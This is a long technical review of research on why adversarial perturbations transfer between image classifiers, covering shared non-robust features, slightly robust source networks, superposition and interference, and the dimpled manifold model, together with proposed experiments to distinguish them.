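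Waseda and colleagues found something similar on CIFAR-10 by making an attack work on two networks at once. They attacked 5,000 images on a ResNet-18 and tested them on a VGG-16. With an ordinary targeted attack, the VGG-16 made the same mistake as the ResNet-18 on 426 images. When the attack also had to work on a DenseNet-121, that number rose to 842, even though the attack failed to fool the ResNet-18 on 1,988 images, up from 414. Among the images that did fool the ResNet-18, the share that caused the same mistake in the VGG-16 rose from 9% to 28%. The ordinary attack evidently used directions that worked better on the ResNet-18 instead of others to which the VGG-16 was also sensitive.

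How much two networks seem to share can depend on the type of attack. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that shared architecture mattered more for transfer under one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more under another. It also warns that a low transfer rate may reflect a poor match between the source and receiving models.

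A low targeted transfer rate is therefore good evidence that separately trained networks don't use mostly the same fragile patterns with similar weights, but poor evidence that they share none. In Waseda and colleagues' test with 100 types of aircraft, targeted attacks on a ResNet-18 usually missed their target on a VGG-16, but 6% to 10% of the VGG-16's errors were the same as the ResNet-18's, depending on the attack. If the errors had been spread evenly across the wrong aircraft types, about 1% would have matched.

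Better attacks do not close the whole gap. Even with the improved loss, attacks built on the standard ResNet-50 made a ViT predict the target class for only 3.9% of images, and CLIP for only 0.4%.

### One image, two wrong answers

When an attack's target is "dog" and the receiving model outputs "frog", the model may still respond to the dog patterns. If Waseda and colleagues' explanation of why models make different mistakes is right, the image may contain patterns of both classes.

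To test whether one image can hold both, they chose two random target classes for each CIFAR-10 training image. They then searched for a single perturbation, with an L2 budget of 1, that would make a ResNet-18 predict the first class and a VGG-16 the second. This worked for 95.4% of the images. They ran the relabeling experiment twice on the same perturbed images, once with each set of targets as labels. The table gives the new networks' accuracy on clean photographs.

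| Labels used for training | New ResNet-18 | New VGG-16 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Targets for the attacked ResNet-18 | 51.3% | 53.9% |
| Targets for the attacked VGG-16 | 10.2% | 71.0% |

In three of the four cases, the new network learned to recognize natural classes, so the same images contained predictive patterns for two different classes. Waseda and colleagues say that every accuracy was above the 10% expected from guessing, but 10.2% is within sampling error of 10%. That result may come from a failed training run rather than a ResNet-18's inability to learn the VGG-16's patterns. When the two attacked networks were both VGG-16s with the same starting weights, a new ResNet-18 reached 63.5% with one set of labels and 11.0% with the other, a gap that a difference in architecture cannot explain.

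The targets were random, so leaked robust features could explain part of these accuracies. A larger limitation is that Waseda and colleagues built the images to cause two different mistakes, with access to both networks, whereas an ordinary targeted attack has one target and access to one network. The experiment shows that networks can share a pattern even when an attack misses its target, but not how often this happens. A closer test would collect ordinary targeted examples that missed, label them with the receiving model's wrong answer, and check whether a new network could learn from them.

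Waseda and colleagues also prove that different weights alone can be enough. Their example adapts the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, with 1,000 noisy signals that each lean slightly toward the correct label. Suppose the average lean is 0.11 and the noise has standard deviation 1. Classifier A weights the signals 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 1,000, and classifier B uses the same weights in reverse order. Both use every signal, and both are about 99.9% accurate.

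Suppose an attacker reverses the lean of the first 500 signals, where B has most of its weight. B's accuracy falls to about 7%, while A is still right about 93% of the time. The attack fails on A even though A uses every feature that B uses.

The example works only because the attack leaves half of the signals unchanged. An L-infinity attack with the same limit on each signal would reverse all 1,000 and fool both classifiers. Different weights therefore prevent transfer only when something, such as a tight L2 budget or a search that favors the source's strongest signals, keeps the attack from changing all the signals the networks share.

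### Slightly robust source networks

In the main experiment of *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, Springer and colleagues varied the source network across ten ResNet-50s, one standard and nine adversarially trained with L2 budgets from 0.01 to 5. The table shows targeted transfer rates for three of them, using the better of the two losses described above.

| Receiving model | Standard source | Source trained with budget 0.1 | Source trained with budget 1 |
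| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50 V2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

Spread evenly over an ImageNet input, a training budget of 0.1 moves each value by only about a fifteenth of one brightness step, whereas the attacks could move each value by sixteen steps. Yet training the source model with this small budget quadrupled the targeted transfer rate on the ResNet-50 V2 and raised it more than eightfold on the ViT. Attacks made on a standard ResNet-50 almost never transferred to CLIP, while those made on a slightly robust one transferred much more often. The CLIP result also bears on whether shared features depend on the training method, since CLIP learned from captions and not from ImageNet labels.

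Reaching a target class could depend on only a few especially vulnerable features. To test whether more than these features transfers, Springer and colleagues also attacked the response of the source model's last layer before its class scores. They perturbed an unrelated starting photograph, still within 16/255, until the source responded to it in nearly the same way as to a target photograph. They then measured the cosine similarity between the receiving model's responses to the perturbed and target photographs, which is 1 when the responses point the same way, and averaged it over 9,900 pairs.

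| Receiving model | Standard source | Budget 0.1 | Budget 1 | Budget 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| VGG-16 | 0.33 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.33 |
| ViT | 0.07 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| CCT (a compact transformer) | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.24 | 0.09 |
| CLIP | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.61 | 0.57 |

These attacks transfer from convolutional networks to transformers, and they transfer better when the source is slightly robust. But a cosine of 0.2 means the responses are far from matching, and values in different rows can't be compared. Targeted attacks from a standard source almost never worked on CLIP, even though its cosine with that source is 0.53. CLIP's responses to any two photographs may be fairly similar, so only the changes along a row are informative.

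Springer and colleagues infer that a slightly robust network's features overlap with those of every standard network they tested, while no standard network's features overlap substantially with those of all the others. A thought experiment by Tramèr and colleagues shows how this could happen. If two models are trained on separate halves of the input features, attacks on one will not fool the other, but an attack on a third model that uses all the features should still fool both. A slightly robust network could be like the third model if losing the most fragile features made it rely on more of the others, though this is only a guess.

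The second half of the inference has weaker support than the first. Every source was a ResNet-50, so the experiments tested only one standard network as a source and cannot show that every other one would transfer as badly. Attacks from that network also produced the target class on DenseNet-121 for more than three quarters of the images, so some pairs of standard networks overlap a good deal. Inferring little overlap from little transfer is also risky, because changing the loss can quadruple the transfer rate.

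Targeted attacks transfer better when the source network is slightly robust. Adversarial training might give the source more features in common with the target, or it might only remove some of the directions that only the source uses, leaving more of each perturbation for directions the networks already shared. Both explanations predict higher transfer and are consistent with the claim that the networks have something in common.

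### Small patterns inside larger ones

Earlier the same year, Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird*, had argued for the hypothesis that standard networks learn many non-robust features that are entangled with robust ones. An entangled feature could respond to a small part of something visible, such as the texture of a dog's nose, that a tiny change can overwrite even though the dog's overall shape remains. Other non-robust features could respond to artifacts of the dataset that have nothing to do with the visible animal.

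For their test, they trained new networks on altered images, the random-target and shifted-target sets, so that the networks would learn mainly non-robust features. They then altered the test photographs so that only robust features should predict the label. To do this, they used the activation-matching procedure of Ilyas and colleagues with an adversarially trained network and no limit on how much each photograph could change.

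If the new networks had learned only artifacts unrelated to robust features, they would have no basis for classifying these images. The table gives their accuracy on clean photographs and on two of the altered test sets, which differ in the L2 budget used to train the robust network.

| Dataset and training set | Clean photographs | Altered, budget 1/16 | Altered, budget 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
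| CIFAR-10, random targets | 46.8% | 23.3% | 21.4% |
| CIFAR-10, shifted targets | 21.9% | 11.1% | 13.2% |
| ImageNet-9, random targets | 49.2% | 24.3% | 31.4% |
| ImageNet-9, shifted targets | 38.3% | 23.2% | 23.7% |

ImageNet-9 is a version of Restricted ImageNet with smaller images. The random-target results could come from leakage, so the shifted-target rows matter more. On CIFAR-10, accuracy in those rows is only 11% to 13%, barely above the 10% expected from guessing. But a network that had learned visible shapes under the wrong labels should score below 10% here, so even this small excess suggests that something else raised its accuracy.

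The ImageNet-9 scores are clearly higher than the 11% expected from guessing, but the classes are very uneven in size. If the test images are as uneven as the original classes, a network that answered "dog" for about 35% of them, whatever they showed, would also score about 24%. The shifted labels give no reason to favor "dog", but networks sometimes have a default answer for unfamiliar images. Accuracy averaged over classes would settle whether such a default explains the scores. On the present numbers, entanglement is probably real, but the experiment doesn't show how much of a standard network's fragility it explains.

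Springer and colleagues also gave the altered CIFAR-10 images to an ordinary ResNet-50. It classified 58.3% correctly when another standard network had guided the alterations, 83.7% when the guide was a network trained with a budget of 1/32, and 56.3% when that budget was 1. They conclude that robust features are more universal, meaning that more networks share them. The peak at very slight robustness partly supports this. But 58.3% is far above the 10% expected from guessing, so the two standard networks, which had the same design, must have had a lot in common as well.

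For small perturbation budgets, entanglement refines the 2019 explanation rather than undercutting it. A nose texture that predicts "dog" and that a small change can reverse is a useful non-robust feature by definition, whether or not it belongs to a visible nose. Entanglement helps explain why such a feature would predict the class and why separate networks would find it. It weakens only the idea that the features are alien to people, since someone might recognize the texture in a close-up of a real dog even if they see nothing in the perturbation.

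The large budgets used in transfer research are more of a problem for the claim that the shared features are non-robust. A change of 16/255 in every value of an ImageNet input has an L2 length of about 24, eight times the budget of 3 that Ilyas and colleagues used on Restricted ImageNet. A pattern that survives every change of length 3 counts as robust under their budget, but an attack of length 24 may still reverse it. The representation attacks in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way* suggest that such patterns help attacks transfer. Attacks made on a network trained to withstand changes of length 3 transferred better than attacks made on a standard network for eight of the twelve receiving models. Part of what networks share at 16/255 is therefore probably robust by Ilyas and colleagues' definition.

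Awad and colleagues reach a similar view using maps of which pixels most affect a network's answer. They found that adversarially trained networks concentrate on the object, and they argue that perturbations aimed at such features affect many models because the features reflect common visual concepts. The maps don't show whether people could see the target class in the perturbation. Even so, high transfer from a robust source at a large budget is weak evidence that the features are both shared and imperceptible.

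### Comparing where networks are sensitive

The July 2026 study compared networks without relying only on attacks. For each photograph it takes the gradient of the loss for the correct class with respect to every pixel value, $g_i$, and reduces it to a sign or a zero:

$$\ell_i = \begin{cases} \mathrm{sgn}(g_i) & \text{if } |g_i| > 10^{-5} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The result is a map of where a small change would raise the loss, lower it, or barely affect it. The similarity of two networks is the cosine between their maps, averaged over 100 photographs. The cosine is 1 for identical maps and about 0 for unrelated ones.

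This similarity was close to zero whenever either network was a standard one and consistently positive among adversarially trained ones. *Measuring Representational Robustness of Neural Networks Through Shared Invariances* (2022) had found a related pattern on CIFAR-10. After adversarial training, different architectures became much more alike in which changes to an image they ignored.

When perturbations were small, attacks transferred better between networks with more similar maps. With untargeted PGD at 4/255, attacks computed on a standard ResNet-50 fooled the three other standard networks on 1.4% to 3.6% of images. Attacks computed on an adversarially trained Swin-B fooled an adversarially trained ViT-B on 13.6% of images, about a third of the 42.0% for attacks computed directly on that ViT-B. The sensitivities that remain after adversarial training seem to be more alike across networks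 than the ones it removes. This counts against the strong claim that standard networks use mostly the same fragile patterns in the same way.

However, a similarity near zero doesn't rule out weaker sharing, as was also true of the gradients that Liu and colleagues compared. Suppose the loss is linear, all the gradient entries have about the same size, and two maps have a cosine of 0.05. A 16/255 attack computed on one network then raises the other's loss as much as a direct attack of 0.8/255 would.

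The maps also don't show how strongly a network responds. Classifiers A and B in Waseda and colleagues' example would have identical maps, because all their weights have the same sign, but one attack fools B and not A. Because the gradient concerns the correct class, the maps show how to make a network stop predicting "dog", which may differ from how to make it predict "frog".

In the July study, untargeted PGD at 16/255 on the adversarially trained Swin-B fooled four standard networks on 68% to 96% of the images, even though robust and standard maps had near-zero similarity, which shows the limits of the measure. The study attributes such high rates partly to distortion, since a large perturbation can damage an image enough to confuse any network. Distortion is a plausible explanation for untargeted attacks, but it cannot explain the targeted results of Springer and colleagues at the same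 budget, because general damage would rarely produce one chosen class out of a thousand. Target-class maps for their slightly robust ResNet-50s would show whether those networks are aligned with standard ones or whether a large budget makes up for a very small overlap.

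## Can similar internal geometry explain transfer instead?

Networks often represent more features than they have dimensions, so the features overlap, and changing one also changes the network's activations for others. If separately trained networks overlap their features in the same way, one perturbation could make all of them predict the same wrong class, even if nothing in the image is evidence for that class. Targeted transfer would then not require a shared feature that predicts the target class.

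### How overlapping directions cause errors

A layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers, which is a point in a space with one dimension per number. Researchers often assume that each feature has its own direction in that space, and that later layers measure a feature by how far the point lies along its direction. Two dimensions have room for only two directions at right angles, but a network can still store three features there if their directions overlap. This is called superposition. The overlap lets one feature change the measurement of another, which is called interference. Interference does little harm if the features rarely occur together.

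Suppose network A collects evidence for three classes and stores it in two dimensions, along

$$v_{\text{dog}} = (1, 0), \qquad v_{\text{frog}} = (0, 1), \qquad v_{\text{ship}} = (-0.6,\ 0.8)$$

The stored point is the sum of these directions, each multiplied by the evidence for its class. The score for a class is the dot product of the stored point with that class's direction. An input with evidence for only one class always gets the right answer. But the ship direction points partly toward the frog direction and partly away from the dog direction, so each unit of evidence for a ship raises the frog score by 0.8 and lowers the dog score by 0.6.

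Network B is the same except that it stores ships in the opposite direction, $(0.6, -0.8)$.

| Evidence for dog, frog, ship | A's scores | A's answer | B's scores | B's answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1.00, 0.00, −0.60 | Dog | 1.00, 0.00, 0.60 | Dog |
| 1, 0, 0.75 | 0.55, 0.60, 0.15 | Frog | 1.45, −0.60, 1.35 | Dog |
| 0.7, 0.3, 0.42 | 0.45, 0.64, 0.24 | Frog | 0.95, −0.04, 0.60 | Dog |

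Dog evidence is the largest in every row, so the correct answer is always "dog". In the second row, the attacker adds only ship evidence, and network A outputs "frog". The third row shows the most efficient attack on A, which also changes ship evidence more than dog or frog evidence. Neither attack fools B, although B recognizes the same three classes in the same number of dimensions. Both attacks would also fool a third network with A's arrangement.

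### A task with a known true class

Edward Stevinson and colleagues tested this mechanism in *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition*, which appeared at ICML 2026 as *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*. They designed a task in which anyone can recompute the true class after a perturbation, whereas with photographs researchers can only assume that a small change preserves it. Each input consists of equal-sized groups of numbers, one group per class, with most of the numbers set to zero. The correct class is the group with the largest sum. A perturbation counts as adversarial only if it changes the network's answer but not the correct class.

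The network compresses the input $x$ into a short list of numbers $h = W_e x$, then computes a score $w_c \cdot h$ for each class $c$. When the list has fewer numbers than there are classes, the class directions $w_c$ have to overlap.

Proposition 1 gives the best attack of a fixed L2 length for raising class $k$'s score relative to class $j$'s:

$$\delta \propto W_e^\top (w_k - w_j)$$

The perturbation changes the gap between the two scores by $(w_k - w_j) \cdot W_e\delta$, which equals the dot product of $\delta$ with $W_e^\top(w_k - w_j)$. This is largest when $\delta$ points in the same direction as $W_e^\top(w_k - w_j)$. For network A, $w_{\text{frog}} - w_{\text{dog}} = (-1, 1)$, so the best attack changes the dog, frog and ship evidence in the proportions −1, 1 and 1.4. The last row of the table above is a step of 0.3 in that direction. A targeted attack may need more than this, because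 the target has to outscore every other class as well as the original one.

PGD perturbations matched the formula closely, with an average cosine of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. Random directions had a cosine of about zero. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because PGD follows gradients, and in a linear network the gradient of the gap between two scores is the vector in the formula. Square Attack, a search method that uses no gradients, still reached a cosine of 0.55 with 90 classes.

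Changing the amount of compression gives better evidence. With as many dimensions as classes, the network learned class directions at right angles, and Stevinson and colleagues found no adversarial examples in 1,000 attempts. Any perturbation that changed the answer had also changed the true class. When they instead forced one class to stay at right angles to the rest, attacks between the other classes left that class's inputs alone. Accuracy under attack, at a budget of 0.2, fell steadily as they packed more classes into each dimension:

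| Size of the compressed list | One class per dimension | Two | Three | Four |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Two dimensions | 98.7% | 75.8% | 31.0% | 11.1% |
| Five dimensions | 92.0% | 87.2% | 59.0% | 33.5% |

So superposition is enough to make a network fragile, at least in this task.

### When networks share an arrangement

Stevinson and colleagues investigated what makes separate networks arrange their classes alike by varying which inputs tended to be active together. In the uncorrelated version, inputs for different classes became active independently. In the paired version, the inputs for each class were active together with those of a partner class. In the global version, the classes formed a ring, and inputs for neighboring classes tended to be active together.

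They trained networks from different random seeds on each version and compared the overlaps between class directions. The table shows similarities for six classes in two dimensions, where 1 means that two networks have the same pattern of overlaps.

| Inputs | Similarity of arrangement | Attacks that transfer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uncorrelated | 0.18 | 5% |
| Paired | 0.47 | 33% |
| Global | 0.92 | 98% |

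The transfer rates were 18%, 32% and 94% in an earlier version of the paper, which used seven classes, so the pattern does not depend on one set of runs.

All the networks in the first row learned the group sums, the features that define the task, yet their attacks hardly transferred. Networks can evidently share predictive features without sharing weaknesses. This does not necessarily contradict the 2019 explanation of transfer by Ilyas and colleagues, which concerns non-robust features, because a group sum is mostly robust at this budget. But the synthetic data contain no obvious non-robust features, and attacks still transferred almost perfectly in the last row.

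Proposition 2 explains why similar arrangements lead to shared attacks. If a second network's directions are a rotated copy of the first's, so that $W_e' = QW_e$ and $w_c' = Qw_c$ for a rotation $Q$, the best attack is the same for both:

$$(QW_e)^\top Q(w_k - w_j) = W_e^\top(w_k - w_j)$$

The rotation also cancels in the class scores. Two such networks give identical scores to every input, clean or perturbed, so no attack can fool only one of them. The proposition therefore covers networks that compute the same function in different internal coordinates. Why separate training would produce nearly the same function is an empirical question, and here the answer was the correlations in the data.

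Transfer from shared interference looks like the middle case from earlier, in which two models share a direction that is meaningless for the target class. With uncorrelated inputs, the interfering evidence is useless or worse, since a large ship sum makes "frog" a less likely label. With global correlations, it is harder to show that the evidence is useless. Neighboring classes are active together, so evidence for one class makes its neighbor more likely to have the largest sum. If neighbors also overlap inside the network, an attack that adds a neighbor's evidence exploits a real correlation.

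The earlier version of the paper argues the opposite, that training keeps classes that often occur together from interfering. The overlaps would then fall on classes that seldom occur together, and the added evidence would point away from the target. Whichever arrangement is right, transfer is highest in the condition where the interfering evidence is most likely to have some predictive value.

### Image classifiers with a narrow last layer

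Stevinson and colleagues forced similar overlaps in vision transformers, ResNet-50s and MLP-Mixers (which use neither convolutions nor attention) by adding a narrow layer just before the class scores. In the transformers, the interference patterns agreed across random seeds.

That agreement does not show that attacks transfer, and the conference version reports no transfer rates for the transformers. The earlier version measured transfer on CIFAR-10 and found that attacks transferred more often between seeds as the layer narrowed from ten dimensions to two. But narrowing the layer also lowered clean accuracy from 81% to 54% and made the networks easier to fool, which raises transfer rates by itself. The trend therefore does not isolate the effect of a shared arrangement.

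Another result from the conference version is awkward for the theory. It gives the accuracy of CIFAR-10 transformers under PGD with an L-infinity budget of 2/255:

| Dimensions for ten classes | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack | Share of clean accuracy kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 57.6% | 11.5% | 20% |
| 3 | 78.2% | 12.9% | 16% |
| 5 | 87.5% | 13.4% | 15% |
| 10 | 89.1% | 13.8% | 15% |

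Stevinson and colleagues use these figures to argue that fragility isn't just a result of reduced capacity. As the layer widened, accuracy on blurred, noisy and otherwise corrupted images rose from 50.2% to 77.2%, while accuracy under attack barely changed. But the figures are also evidence against overlapping class directions as the main cause of fragility in these networks. A layer with ten dimensions can fit ten class directions at right angles. That much room eliminated adversarial examples in the synthetic task but made almost no difference here, and the network with the narrowest layer kept the largest share of its accuracy under attack.

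Interference in earlier layers could still explain the transfer. Those layers probably represent far more than ten features, and widening the last layer doesn't address interference there. This defense is reasonable, but nobody has a list of those layers' true features to check it against.

The shared arrangement disappeared when Stevinson and colleagues started from a transformer pretrained on about 14 million images. The transformer reached nearly perfect accuracy on CIFAR-10, and its class directions spread out evenly in a different order each time. The researchers suggest that networks trained only on CIFAR-10 share an arrangement because the same pairs of classes are hard for them to tell apart. If so, the geometry at least partly reflects something about the photographs, such as the resemblance between cats and dogs.

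They present superposition as sufficient but not necessary for adversarial vulnerability, and their account as complementary to others. The earlier version gives a counterexample to necessity, a network that adds two numbers and keeps the remainder after division by a fixed number. The network represents the numbers as waves of a few frequencies, with the features at right angles and so not in superposition, yet small perturbations that disturb those waves still fool it. None of the attacks transferred to networks that had learned different frequencies, even though all the networks solved the task perfectly. Evidently, attacks don't transfer between vulnerable networks that lack shared structure.

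### Does adversarial training reduce superposition?

Gorton and Lewis (2025) go further in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, where they take seriously the possibility that superposition is the primary cause of adversarial examples.

Their small networks had to compress 100 features into 20 dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were rarer, the networks stored more of them per dimension, which mostly made the networks easier to disturb. Adversarial training lowered the number of features per dimension. In one pair of networks, interference was about twice as strong in the ordinary network as in the adversarially trained one.

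In one exception, vulnerability dropped when the networks began storing features in pairs that pointed in opposite directions, although this is a form of superposition. So the arrangement of features matters as well as the amount of superposition. These experiments used attacks meant to increase reconstruction error rather than to produce a chosen class, so the results don't bear directly on targeted transfer.

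Gorton and Lewis had no way to control superposition in a full-sized network, so they fitted sparse autoencoders to the internal layers of ResNet-18s that other researchers had adversarially trained on ImageNet. A sparse autoencoder rewrites a layer's values as a combination of a few directions from a long learned list. The more robust the ResNet-18, the more accurately the autoencoder could reconstruct its layers with a given number of active directions. Gorton and Lewis infer that the robust networks had less superposition, and say they can think of no other explanation. Another possible explanation is that robust networks discard fine detail, which would leave less to reconstruct whether or not the remaining features overlapped.

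Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, found that adversarial training can also have the opposite effect. They too fitted sparse autoencoders, but counted how many features a layer effectively uses:

$$F = e^{H(p)}, \qquad H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

Here $p_i$ is feature $i$'s share of the total activation. Two features with equal shares count as 2, and two with shares of 90% and 10% count as about 1.4. Their measure of superposition is $F$ divided by the number of neurons.

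In a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, adversarial training cut the effective number of features by up to half in early layers and raised it up to fourfold in late ones. Across experiments, wide networks with easy tasks tended to gain features, and narrow networks with hard tasks tended to lose them. This could reconcile the two ResNet-18 results, because ImageNet is a much harder task than CIFAR-10 for a network of that size. The pattern is harder to reconcile with superposition as the primary cause of fragility, because if a network can become more robust while packing in more features, the amount of packing does not determine how fragile it is.

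Gorton and Lewis make an argument about transfer but do not test it experimentally. They reason that networks tend to overlap features that seldom occur together, since such overlaps rarely cause errors. Networks trained on similar data should therefore develop similar overlaps and have similar weaknesses.

They explain the relabeling results by saying that attacks encode "interfering combinations of genuinely useful circuits". This is close to the 2019 conclusion, because a new network can learn the true classes from useful circuits only if the perturbations carry predictive information. In the example with dogs, frogs and ships, the best attack on network A adds 0.3 units of real frog evidence, which could help a new network recognize frogs, and 0.42 units of ship evidence, which would train it to label ships as frogs.

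### Boundaries close to every image

*The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning* concerns a different kind of geometry, the position of a network's decision boundary. The rival interpretation of the relabeling experiment discussed earlier came from this paper's description of natural images as a thin sheet close to the boundary, but the paper also contains claims about how networks become fragile.

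Adi Shamir and colleagues divide training into two phases. The boundary first moves close to the whole sheet, then slowly forms shallow dimples that put each training image on the correct side. When they trained a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, the average distance from test images to the boundary fell rapidly during the first few passes through the data, then fluctuated without falling further. Their account predicts this pattern, but other accounts of training could also allow for it.

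They also split perturbations into a part along the sheet and a part perpendicular to it, using a heavily compressing autoencoder to estimate where the sheet lies. The perpendicular part looked like noise and was almost enough on its own to change the network's answer. The part along the sheet barely affected the class scores, but people could interpret it. When the attack pushed an 8 toward "2", this part began to open the digit's two loops. Ordinary perturbations seem to include faint, recognizable features of the target class, which fits the leakage Goh measured in the random-target set.

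The perpendicular part may still be related to the class. An autoencoder that compresses heavily discards fine detail, which could include faint predictive patterns. Shamir and colleagues themselves associate the perpendicular directions with non-robust features and call the two accounts complementary.

"The Dimpled Manifold Model of Adversarial Examples in Machine Learning" names transfer as the main problem its model leaves open, and suggests that the common shape of the sheet may help to solve it. The shape alone can't be enough. A flat sheet in three dimensions has only one perpendicular direction, so two boundaries near it can differ only by passing above or below. But a CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, and a typical autoencoder's sheet has ten to a hundred times fewer dimensions, which leaves more than 2,700 perpendicular directions. Two networks could both have boundaries close to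 the cat images and still have their dimples in unrelated directions, and then an attack on one would not fool the other. Something else has to align the dimples, and either predictive patterns or shared interference could do so.

The model does suggest why attacks from slightly robust networks transfer so well. Adversarial training deepens the dimples, so the attack's direction turns partly along the sheet, toward visible features of the target. Other networks are more likely to respond to these features.

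### Tests that would separate the accounts

All three accounts are consistent with the transfer of ordinary attacks, but they predict different results when researchers change the labels, the network or the data.

| Test | Shared predictive features | Shared interference | Boundary near the sheet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Training on a shifted-target set | The new network recognizes clean images | It fails if the attack works only through overlaps | It recognizes clean images if perturbed pictures of every class are present |
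| Networks with room for every feature | Attacks still work and transfer | Attacks need another mechanism | Attacks still work |
| Networks trained on different images | Attacks transfer if the same patterns predict the class | Transfer falls if different features occur together | Attacks transfer only if the images lie on a similar sheet |

The shifted-target accuracy of 43.7% on photographs is evidence that interference isn't the whole explanation. The synthetic task could provide a useful comparison, because its main predictive signal is the group sums, and an adversarial perturbation by definition leaves the true class's sum the largest. With shifted targets, the largest sum would be paired with the wrong label, so a new network should learn the wrong classes. If it learned the true ones instead, faint predictive patterns would no longer be needed to explain the success on photographs.

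Nakkiran's non-transferable attacks are consistent with both predictive features and interference. An attack that transferred but gave a new network nothing to learn from would be more informative, and the theory of interference suggests a way to build one. An attacker could take the best perturbation for a pair of classes and cancel the changes to both classes' own inputs, leaving only the evidence for other classes, as in the second row of the first table. This perturbation would contain no direct evidence for the target, but with a large enough budget it should still transfer between networks with globally correlated inputs. Training a new network on the relabeled perturbed examples would show whether the perturbation contains indirect evidence.

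Removing compression from an image classifier is much harder, as the transformers with ten dimensions for ten classes showed. Researchers would have to reduce interference throughout a network and check that they had succeeded. They would use sparse autoencoders for the check, but Gorton and Lewis got a different impression of what adversarial training does from these tools than Bereska and colleagues did.

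A more practical test would train two networks on equivalent photographs of dogs and frogs, but with entirely different other classes. Attacks from dog to frog should still transfer fairly well if the networks share patterns that distinguish frogs from dogs, but transfer should drop sharply if it depends on how the networks fit all their classes together. A moderate drop would be ambiguous, because changing the other classes could also change which patterns of dogs and frogs are worth learning. The halves of MNIST that Szegedy and colleagues used cannot distinguish the accounts, since both contain the same predictive patterns and combinations of features.
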